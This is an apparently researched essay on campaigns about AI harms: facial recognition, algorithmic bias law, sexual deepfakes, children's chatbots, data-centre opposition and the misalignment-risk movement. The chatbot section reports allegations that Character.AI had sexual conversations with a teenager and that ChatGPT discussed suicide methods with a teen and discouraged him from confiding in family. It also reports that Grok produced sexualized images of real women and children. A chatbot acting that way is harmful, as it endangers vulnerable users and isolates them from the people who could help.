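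Meanwhile, the federal government has been spreading the technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to offer potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face, according to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). Some local police already had access that June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). A city can forbid its own officers to use such an app, but it has no authority over federal agents. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require federal systems to have explicit authorization from Congress. Supporters first introduced such a bill in June 2020, but Congress has never passed one.

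### Jobs, loans and benefits

Williams knew that he had not stolen any watches, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know whether the software was unfair or other candidates were better. Evidence of bias appears only when someone compares many decisions, and usually only the company can do that. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and found that people with a clear personal loss usually start the challenge themselves. When the harm is diffuse or hard to attribute, an organization generally has to act for the people affected.

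The dispute over Britain's school-leaving grades shows how much visibility matters. In August 2020, an algorithm replaced exams cancelled because of the pandemic, and it lowered about 40 percent of the grades that teachers in England had predicted. Students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with the predictions. They protested, and the government abandoned the algorithm within four days.

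The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to surface. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The officials could not see why the model had flagged a family. The authority often treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. These demands ruined tens of thousands of families. A lawyer, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

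Campaigners often cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as proof of what biased algorithms can do, but the parents had organized around their debts because they couldn't see the risk scores. Amnesty International published its main report on the model in October 2021, nine months after the government fell, so that report cannot have brought the government down. Harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored appeals also caused much of the harm, so a fair model would have spread it more evenly but not prevented it.

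A lawsuit over hiring software has become a test case in the United States. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers had rejected him for more than a hundred jobs he applied for through its software. Workday replied that employers make the decisions, but in July 2024 a federal judge let him argue that the company acts as their agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

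Even fewer people have sued over automated credit decisions. In 2019 a software developer complained publicly that Apple's credit card had offered him twenty times his wife's limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The story spread widely, but a striking comparison between two people may be poor evidence of how a system treats millions. New York's financial regulator examined the lending data and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women.

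Even people with all the data can disagree about what counts as bias. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. If a program catches 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, then it wrongly flags 40 percent of those who don't reoffend in the first group (20 of 50) and 10 percent in the second (8 of 80).

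| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders it catches | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| People it flags | 50 | 20 |
| Innocent people it flags | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Mathematicians have proved that an imperfect program cannot equalize all of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Campaigners who demand an unbiased algorithm therefore have to say which kind of equality they want, and that choice is political. A rule against arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone is much easier to write.

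### What anti-discrimination law supplied

In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that an employer can break the law with a test that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes Black applicants, unless the test is relevant to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The doctrine suits claims about software well, because a plaintiff does not have to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate. It also meant that Mobley could sue under decades-old statutes, without a new law on AI in hiring.

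Algorithmic bias is a clear case of grafting. Campaigners did not have to persuade anyone that racial discrimination is wrong. Civil rights organizations saw algorithmic bias as a new form of something they already fought, so they could take up the cause without changing their mission. They had lawyers, local branches and contacts in city councils. The large disarmament groups could have offered similar help to campaigners against autonomous weapons in 2009, but they thought the danger was science fiction.

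Campaigners against facial recognition could not build on discrimination law as directly. Under the US Constitution, a person who accuses police of racial discrimination generally has to show intent, which is nearly impossible when the evidence is a bad software match. The lawsuits over wrongful arrests therefore rely mainly on the older right not to be arrested without probable cause. Race nonetheless made the issue important to organizations and councils.

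Advocates can also use privacy law to challenge automated decisions. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it interfered too much with private life. The organizations that sued didn't have to show that the system had treated anyone unequally.

### If accuracy is the complaint

Companies can answer a campaign about inaccuracy by making their products more accurate. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 percent to under 2 percent. This was a success, but it also removed a reason to object to the product. Arguments about accuracy can also lead to laws that permit facial recognition once it is accurate enough. Virginia's 2022 law, for example, lets police use software that identifies people correctly at least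 98 percent of the time in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups.

Ed Bridges, whose face police cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police in August 2020, partly because the force had never properly checked its software for bias. He did not have to prove that the software was biased. A government laboratory then tested the system and reported in 2023 that it found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the recommended settings. British forces have since greatly expanded their use of live facial recognition and cite that test to defend it.

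Many activists anticipated this and asked for bans. They argued that police would use an accurate system mostly in the neighbourhoods they already watch most closely, so better software could make discriminatory policing more effective. The San Francisco coalition's statement does not mention error rates and calls face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy". But Aaron Peskin, who wrote the ordinance, said that the technology was "not ready for prime time", which implies that it might be ready one day.

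A ban on facial recognition avoids that difficulty, but police say the technology has helped them find suspects in shootings and sexual assaults. A council that bans it has to accept that some such cases may go unsolved, and fewer councils were willing to do so as crime rose after 2020. Demands for corroborating evidence have had wider support, partly because police departments say their policies already require it.

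### Europe's compromise

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some practices and sets technical standards. Since February 2025 it has forbidden companies to scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or security footage to build recognition databases. It also forbids software that infers race, religion or sexual orientation from a person's body or face, with a few exceptions. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent attack or threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law permitting it and authorization from a court or independent authority. The act still lets police search recorded footage later, as Detroit's police did, under separate conditions.

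A coalition called Reclaim Your Face had campaigned for a ban on biometric mass surveillance since 2020. The European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live identification in June 2023, but national governments insisted on exceptions that December. The campaign plausibly contributed to the restrictions, since the Commission's first draft had wider exceptions, but governments kept the uses they cared about most.

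The act treats software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in spring 2026 both the Parliament and the member states backed moving the date for these uses to December 2027. The bans therefore took effect long before the duties that would help a rejected job applicant.

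Enforcement is difficult even where the rules are clear. European privacy regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built its database from scraped photographs. Pi and colleagues note that the company has not complied and has no office or assets in the EU.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It would have required companies using AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but voiced misgivings publicly, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). Three days later a federal court blocked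 enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026).

Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows how much the approach changed.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people when software is involved in an important decision |
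| Paperwork | Regular assessments of the risk of discrimination | Documents on intended uses, training data and known limitations |
| After a refusal | Explanation, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation |

Rejected applicants keep most of the same individual rights, but companies no longer have a general duty to look for bias, which leaves that work to applicants, the people least able to detect a pattern. The new law does specify how courts should divide fault between a developer and the company using its software in suits under existing discrimination law, which could help people in Mobley's position.

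The timing suggests that the lawsuit hurried the legislature, but it cannot be the only reason legislators replaced the law. They had been trying to revise it since 2024 under pressure from business, and only one state senator voted against the replacement. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

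The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit might still delay it. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait at least a year after publishing its final rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). Consumer and privacy groups led by EPIC asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

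New York City's experience suggests that passing a rule on algorithmic bias doesn't ensure that it can be enforced. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers a few months later found audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered them, so nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

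### The charge of ideology

The Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also made a more serious legal argument, that a developer who must prevent unequal outcomes between races has to take race into account when building the product, and that doing so is itself discrimination. The law firm Proskauer quotes the filing as saying that the law "effectively requires" developers to use characteristics such as race.

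Whether this is right depends on how a developer corrects the bias. Suppose a hiring program favours men because it gives points for having played college football. The developer can remove those points and still score everyone by the same rule. Or the developer can set a lower passing score for women, which American employment law has explicitly forbidden since 1991. Colorado's first law required reasonable care, not equal results, so it did not obviously require a lower passing score. The government's objection to the exemption for software meant to increase diversity was stronger, because the exemption treated some uses of race more leniently than others.

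The EU's AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. Without such data, developers often cannot tell whether a program treats groups differently.

The dispute over Colorado was part of a wider federal effort. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a further federal proposal in July 2026 named Colorado's first law, although the state had already repealed it. Early state AI laws had often won votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, link the later division partly to AI becoming associated with issues already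 linked to one party.

Tying algorithmic bias to civil rights law won over the ACLU and city councils, but it also made the issue easier to attack. It became part of an old American argument about race, and opponents of diversity programmes could reuse the arguments they already had. Campaigners who talk about wrongful arrest or surveillance are less exposed, since conservatives often distrust government monitoring too. Still, the president cannot repeal the employment statutes by executive order, and Mobley does not need a federal agency's permission to sue under them.

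## Sexual deepfakes, children's chatbots and data centres

Algorithmic bias became a partisan issue in the United States, but three newer AI issues have largely avoided this, and each gained organized advocates within about three years. Teenagers and their parents won a federal law against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths have won state laws and product changes. Residents' groups have stopped or delayed dozens of data centres, which house the servers that run AI.

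### Two high schools and a federal law

On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, who was 14, woke up in Aledo, Texas, to frantic messages from a friend. Someone had used AI to turn ordinary photographs from their social media accounts into nudes. Within a day, pictures of nine girls were going round the school, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). The same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used an app to do the same to them. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, campaigned with her family for the next year and a half, according to CBS News' report *New Jersey teen victimized by AI porn attends "Take it Down Act"*.

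No advocacy organization backed either family at first. The pictures of Berry stayed online for nine months until Senator Ted Cruz of Texas helped get them removed, according to Erie News Now's *New federal law that cracks down on deepfake revenge porn images*. Cruz, a Republican, then sponsored the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The law came nineteen months after the first publicity.

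| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Classmates circulate fake nudes in Aledo and Westfield |
| June 2024 | Cruz and Klobuchar introduce the bill |
| December 2024 | The Senate passes it, but the House does not vote on it |
| February 2025 | The Senate passes it again, unanimously |
| 28 April 2025 | The House passes it by 409 votes to 2 |
| 19 May 2025 | President Trump signs it |
| 19 May 2026 | Platforms' duty to remove images begins |

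The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, as The Media Line explains. Most states already punished people who shared real intimate images, but only 20 had laws that explicitly covered deepfakes, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down Act' bill*. The sponsors were therefore extending a rule that almost everyone accepted.

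Deepfake pornography began spreading in 2017, and its early targets were mostly actresses and other adult women. Members of Congress introduced bills against deepfakes from 2018 onwards, but none that dealt with sexual images had become law by 2023. By then the victims were schoolchildren whose mothers could speak for them, and the software had become so easy to use that any classmate could make the images. Because these two changes happened together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to organized advocacy.

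The bill's supporters had little else in common. CNN reported that Melania Trump lobbied House members and invited Berry to her husband's address to Congress. The evangelical group Focus on the Family welcomed the House vote in Daily Citizen's *First Lady Melania Trump Celebrates House’s Passage of Take It Down Act*. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap also backed the bill. Most large platforms' rules already prohibited these images, so the law placed little extra burden on them.

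Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected mainly to the removal duty. They argued that a platform facing a penalty if it doesn't act within 48 hours will usually delete an image without checking the complaint. Copyright law lets people sue over knowingly false removal requests, but the Take It Down Act has no such deterrent. Critics also worried about political abuse, particularly after Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Thomas Massie, one of two House members who voted against the bill, called it "ripe for abuse".

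The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned against non-consensual intimate images for more than a decade, welcomed the new criminal offence but opposed the removal duty, fearing that people would misuse it and that it would do little for victims. If central organizations decide which causes succeed, as one theory holds, the bill should have struggled without the full support of the leading specialist group, but only two House members opposed it. The families had gone straight to a senator, who gave them the platform that a central organization normally provides.

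### Lawsuits over children's deaths

Character.AI is a service on which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself at 14. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that the company lacked adequate safeguards for a child who talked about suicide. The company denied responsibility and argued that the constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge said she was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage. Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

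The second prominent case concerned ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They alleged that it discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in court that he had broken its terms of use, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. The company introduced parental controls a month after the suit.

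Transcripts show what a chatbot wrote, but not what a child would have done without it. Overall numbers don't settle that either. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Among that many troubled people, some would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others.

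Organizations that already worked on a similar problem were ready to help these parents, much as civil rights groups had taken up algorithmic bias. Garcia's lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was already suing social networks on behalf of families. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on children's entertainment, was already lobbying about social media and began lobbying about chatbots too. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta said it had removed the passages. A month later Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas testified before a Senate subcommittee.

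### What the parents have changed

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. A California law with similar duties took effect in January 2026. It adds protections for users the company knows to be children, including limits on sexual material, and lets people who have been harmed sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the same day he vetoed a stronger bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose other dangers. He said that bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

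Character.AI went further than either state required. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors'. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision, which is good evidence that outside pressure mattered but does not show how much the parents' lawsuits contributed.

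Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a large group of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, told the court that any sale had to address children's safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their allegation that the company had marketed its service as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The company cited high costs as well as potential litigation, so litigation is probably only part of the reason it failed.

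The bankruptcy soon became a fight over what children had told the chatbots. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company planned to auction its users' conversations, including those of 2.1 million minors, and that the only bidder it had disclosed was set up a day before the company chose it. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. In December the company announced a bid of more than $32 million for the service, subject to court approval. It also said the transfer would exclude under-18s' accounts and data, an exclusion that the attorneys general's objection plausibly secured.

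States have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

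### What residents have against data centres

Large data centres need a great deal of electricity, land and often water for cooling. Neighbours also complain about noise from fans and backup generators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current movement against data centres to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility belonging to Elon Musk's xAI. These groups had long argued that industry puts its dirtiest plants in Black neighbourhoods.

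The most widespread complaint about data centres concerns electricity bills. When a data centre needs new power lines or plants, the utility may recover part of the cost from all its customers. According to NPR (2026), a 2024 study for Virginia's state government estimated that residents could be paying up to $37 more a month by 2040. The independent monitor of the largest American electricity market, which covers Virginia and twelve other states, has blamed data centres for most of a steep rise in the price of reserving power supplies. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024 average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. Both findings can be true because the effect depends on whether a region has spare capacity and how regulators divide the costs.

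### Counting the stopped projects

Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures on opposition to data centres in the United States. It counts projects that local opponents have blocked or delayed.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
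| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The number of active opposition groups more than doubled in three months, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). It then barely grew, reaching 843 at the end of the second quarter, with groups in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. The article also reports that the 45 affected projects were more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch had begun tracking in the period.

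A delayed project may still go ahead, so these figures overstate what opponents have stopped for good. The research firm Relae's count is a better guide because it includes only cancellations that followed community opposition. Relae found 16 from July to September 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, against seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Those developers may also have had other reasons to withdraw. *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026) reports that investors had also become less enthusiastic about data centres by November.

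### Why a small group can stop a large project

A developer that wants to build on farmland usually needs a council or county board to rezone it. That board may have five members, each elected by a few hundred or a few thousand people, and it has to meet in public. Opponents can fill the room at meetings and vote the members out at elections. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four council members on the ballot after the council approved a $6 billion project, according to Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026).

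Opponents of a data centre also have an easier task than campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty, because the data centre cannot be built without approval, whereas the treaty campaigners fail if governments do nothing. The opponents need to persuade only three members of a five-member board to vote no. Even a delay can help them, because a developer in a hurry may look for another site.

Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists several communities that suspended data centre construction before any company had proposed to build there. Independence County, Arkansas, did so until 2031, citing its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, declared a one-year pause after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Minnesota. In June 2026 Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted on California's first permanent ban, which its organizers hoped other cities would copy,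 according to Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. Neighbouring Alhambra held a similar vote five months later. This spread resembles the cascade in the norm life cycle, but among local governments instead of countries.

A local refusal can still fail, and a small board may not have the money to defend its decision in court. *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach* (Lord, 2026) reports that four of the five board members in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a huge project involving OpenAI and Oracle in September 2025. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land, and the township settled. Fortune (2026) reported that construction began within weeks of the vote.

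### The case for building

Supporters say data centres bring investment to places that badly need it. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, welcomed Meta's proposal to build one of the world's largest. She told NPR that such projects put a great deal of capital into rural areas that are losing people (Michigan Public, *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*, 2026). Data centres can also bring in a lot of tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of them, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres and has been able to lower its property tax rate.

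Critics reply that a finished data centre employs few people for its size and that many states exempt the equipment from sales tax. Developers have tried to answer complaints about electricity and water by building their own power plants and using cooling systems that recycle water. But on-site gas plants draw new objections, and a large enough site can strain a small town's water supply even with efficient cooling.

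Offering residents money does not seem to help much. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired and that Heatmap's own polling helps explain why. People who object to noise or to losing farmland may see a payment as an admission that the project will do harm. Still, 44 percent of Americans said in a September 2025 poll that they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025).

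### The November 2026 votes

Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and the side that favoured restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026) tracked all 47 and calculates in *Data Center Doldrums* that this side received 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

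The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a proposal to require a public hearing and an outside review before approval of large industrial projects. The measure did not contain the words "data center". Restrictions averaged 76 percent support where the ballot used those words and 64 percent where it did not. That gap may partly reflect other differences between the measures, but it suggests that using the term now increases support for restrictions.

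These results are better evidence about towns with a dispute than about the country as a whole. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney, and people seldom collect signatures for a vote they expect to lose. Ten of the measures were only advisory. Still, such margins in so many places, including rural Republican ones, are strong evidence that opposition extends well beyond a few activists.

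The effect of data centres on the races for governor and Congress is less clear. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship of Georgia after calling for a statewide pause on construction, and Amy Acton won in Ohio after campaigning against data centres. Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026) argues that the swings in such races were too large for the industry to say it played no part. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue.

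But Democrats gained almost everywhere. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, is sympathetic to the opposition to data centres but lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports an analysis by a group called Humans First, but the swing means little unless it was larger than in similar counties without projects. Lundry thinks voters were mainly angry about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it they could see. That fits the exit polls, because someone worried about bills could truthfully name data centres as a top issue.

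Politicians had begun to change their positions before anyone voted. According to Brookings, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, endorsed an audit of data centre development after his opponent called him too sympathetic to the industry, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules after a Republican made the same charge. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, suspended construction of very large data centres for a year. Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, spent more than $2 million on one primary advertisement promising to protect the state from data centres that "jack up utility rates", the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Donalds presented this as loyalty to Trump, whose administration was promoting the industry, so his choice of words is especially good evidence that the opponents' framing had caught on.

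### Two routes to a fast campaign

Sympathetic victims explain why the campaigns over sexual deepfakes and children's chatbots moved quickly, but not why the campaign against data centres did. Berry, Mani, Setzer and Raine were identifiable children whose parents could campaign, and few people would blame the children for what happened. Opponents of data centres have no equivalent victims, since the typical injury is a higher bill or a constant hum. But the people harmed live near one another, and a nearby official can prevent the harm.

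| | Sexual deepfakes | Children's chatbots | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Named teenagers | Named children | Neighbours and electricity customers |
| Who decides | Congress | Courts, state legislatures and companies | Councils, county boards and local voters |
| Existing rule to build on | Bans on sharing real intimate images | Product liability and consumer protection | Zoning |
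| Cost to companies | Low for large platforms | High for companion services | High, unless another site will do |

Pi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion after studying 43 disputes over AI. They identify five groups of factors that shape the outcome, including how tangible the harm is, how costly the change would be for the institution and whether anyone can enforce it. Several of these usually have to be favourable at once. The deepfake and chatbot campaigns both had sympathetic victims, but only the deepfake campaign quickly produced a federal law. The difference in cost probably explains much of this. Removing illegal pictures does not threaten a social network's business, while keeping children away from companion chatbots removes many of the customers.

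All three campaigns did well, so a proper test would also need to include issues that had sympathetic victims or a local permit process but attracted no campaign.

### Narrow rules

These campaigns won so quickly partly because they asked for limited things. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish an image or threaten to, but not people who make one and keep it. It places no duty on companies that sell the software and gives victims no right to sue. In January 2026, users of X, the social network, prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized pictures of real women and some children. Because the chatbot posted many of these pictures itself, it was unclear whom the act's criminal provisions would cover, and the act's removal duty would not take effect for another four months. xAI restricted the feature after governments in several countries threatened action or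 opened investigations.

The first chatbot laws mainly require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human and to respond to users who are suicidal. These reminders may do little for someone who already knows the chatbot is not human and is attached to it anyway, as Setzer's family believe he was. The laws also depend on how they define companion chatbots, and lawyers can argue over how far that definition covers a general assistant like the one Adam Raine used.

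Opponents of data centres have won the narrowest rules, each covering a single town or county. A developer refused in one place can apply in the next, so neighbouring communities have begun to act before a developer applies. State rules would reduce that problem. More than 300 bills on data centres reached state legislatures in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Most of these measures concern power, water, land and taxes. They can make AI more expensive to build or move it elsewhere, but they do not govern what companies do with the computers in a data centre.

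## How warnings of catastrophic misalignment became a protest movement

People who fear catastrophic misalignment worry mainly about what AI companies do with their computers. For years they had support from researchers, wealthy donors and famous people, but very few organizations that recruited members or held marches. In the autumn of 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to one protest group's campaign, and unions, climate activists and consumer advocates backed a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Many of these new allies seem to care at least as much about jobs, surveillance and data centres as about AI escaping human control.

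### Three open letters

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company stopped.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was probably easy to sign because it did not require anyone to act.

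In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people with unusually mixed politics signed, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this time.

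The letters helped make a fringe worry respectable, but they are weak evidence that advocacy groups took up the issue, because individuals signed them and signing takes no staff time or money.

### Donors instead of members

*Existential Advocacy*, a 2024 study by the legal scholar John Bliss, examines how people working on existential risk thought about advocacy before there were marches. Existential risk covers human extinction and anything else that would permanently ruin humanity's future. Bliss interviewed 53 people in the field and observed the Legal Priorities Project, a group of lawyers working on these risks. The field grew out of two decades of academic research centred on Oxford. By the time Bliss published his study, it had produced dozens of non-profits but had only just entered law and politics.

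Bliss puts the field's funding at several billion dollars or more, although the figures he cites cover the whole effective altruism movement, which also funds other causes. Activists with a neglected cause usually have to seek money and contacts from large organizations. People worried about misalignment had their own donors, so they probably had less reason to approach Amnesty International or a trade union. But relying on a few rich people made them vulnerable. Sam Bankman-Fried had pledged to spend much of his fortune, once valued at $29 billion, on reducing existential risk, and criticism of the movement intensified after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

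The advocates also used an unusual method, which Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", to decide what to do. They followed formal procedures to select the goals and strategies likely to do the most good, and tried to correct for their own cognitive biases. Bliss considers this an innovation in public-interest law but thinks it creates tension when advocates try to mobilize a broader movement. People who expect to revise their goals as the evidence changes may find it hard to commit to a slogan. Founders Pledge reasoned in a similar way when it advised donors to fund research on military AI rather than concentrate on a ban.

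### Harm without victims

Lawmakers often responded to these advocates by asking how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", as one of Bliss's interviewees put it. Another interviewee said future generations cannot speak up for themselves because there is "no time travel". Lawyers can try to represent them by building on existing law. Bliss cites research that found references to future generations in 81 national constitutions, and in 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled against a climate law partly for their sake. But campaigners for people not yet born have no individual's story to tell a Senate committee, as the parents of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer had.

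Misalignment could kill people who are alive now, so campaigners don't have to appeal to concern for future generations. But if everyone is a potential victim, no particular group has more reason than others to organize, unlike the residents near a proposed data centre, who know they would be affected and can meet locally.

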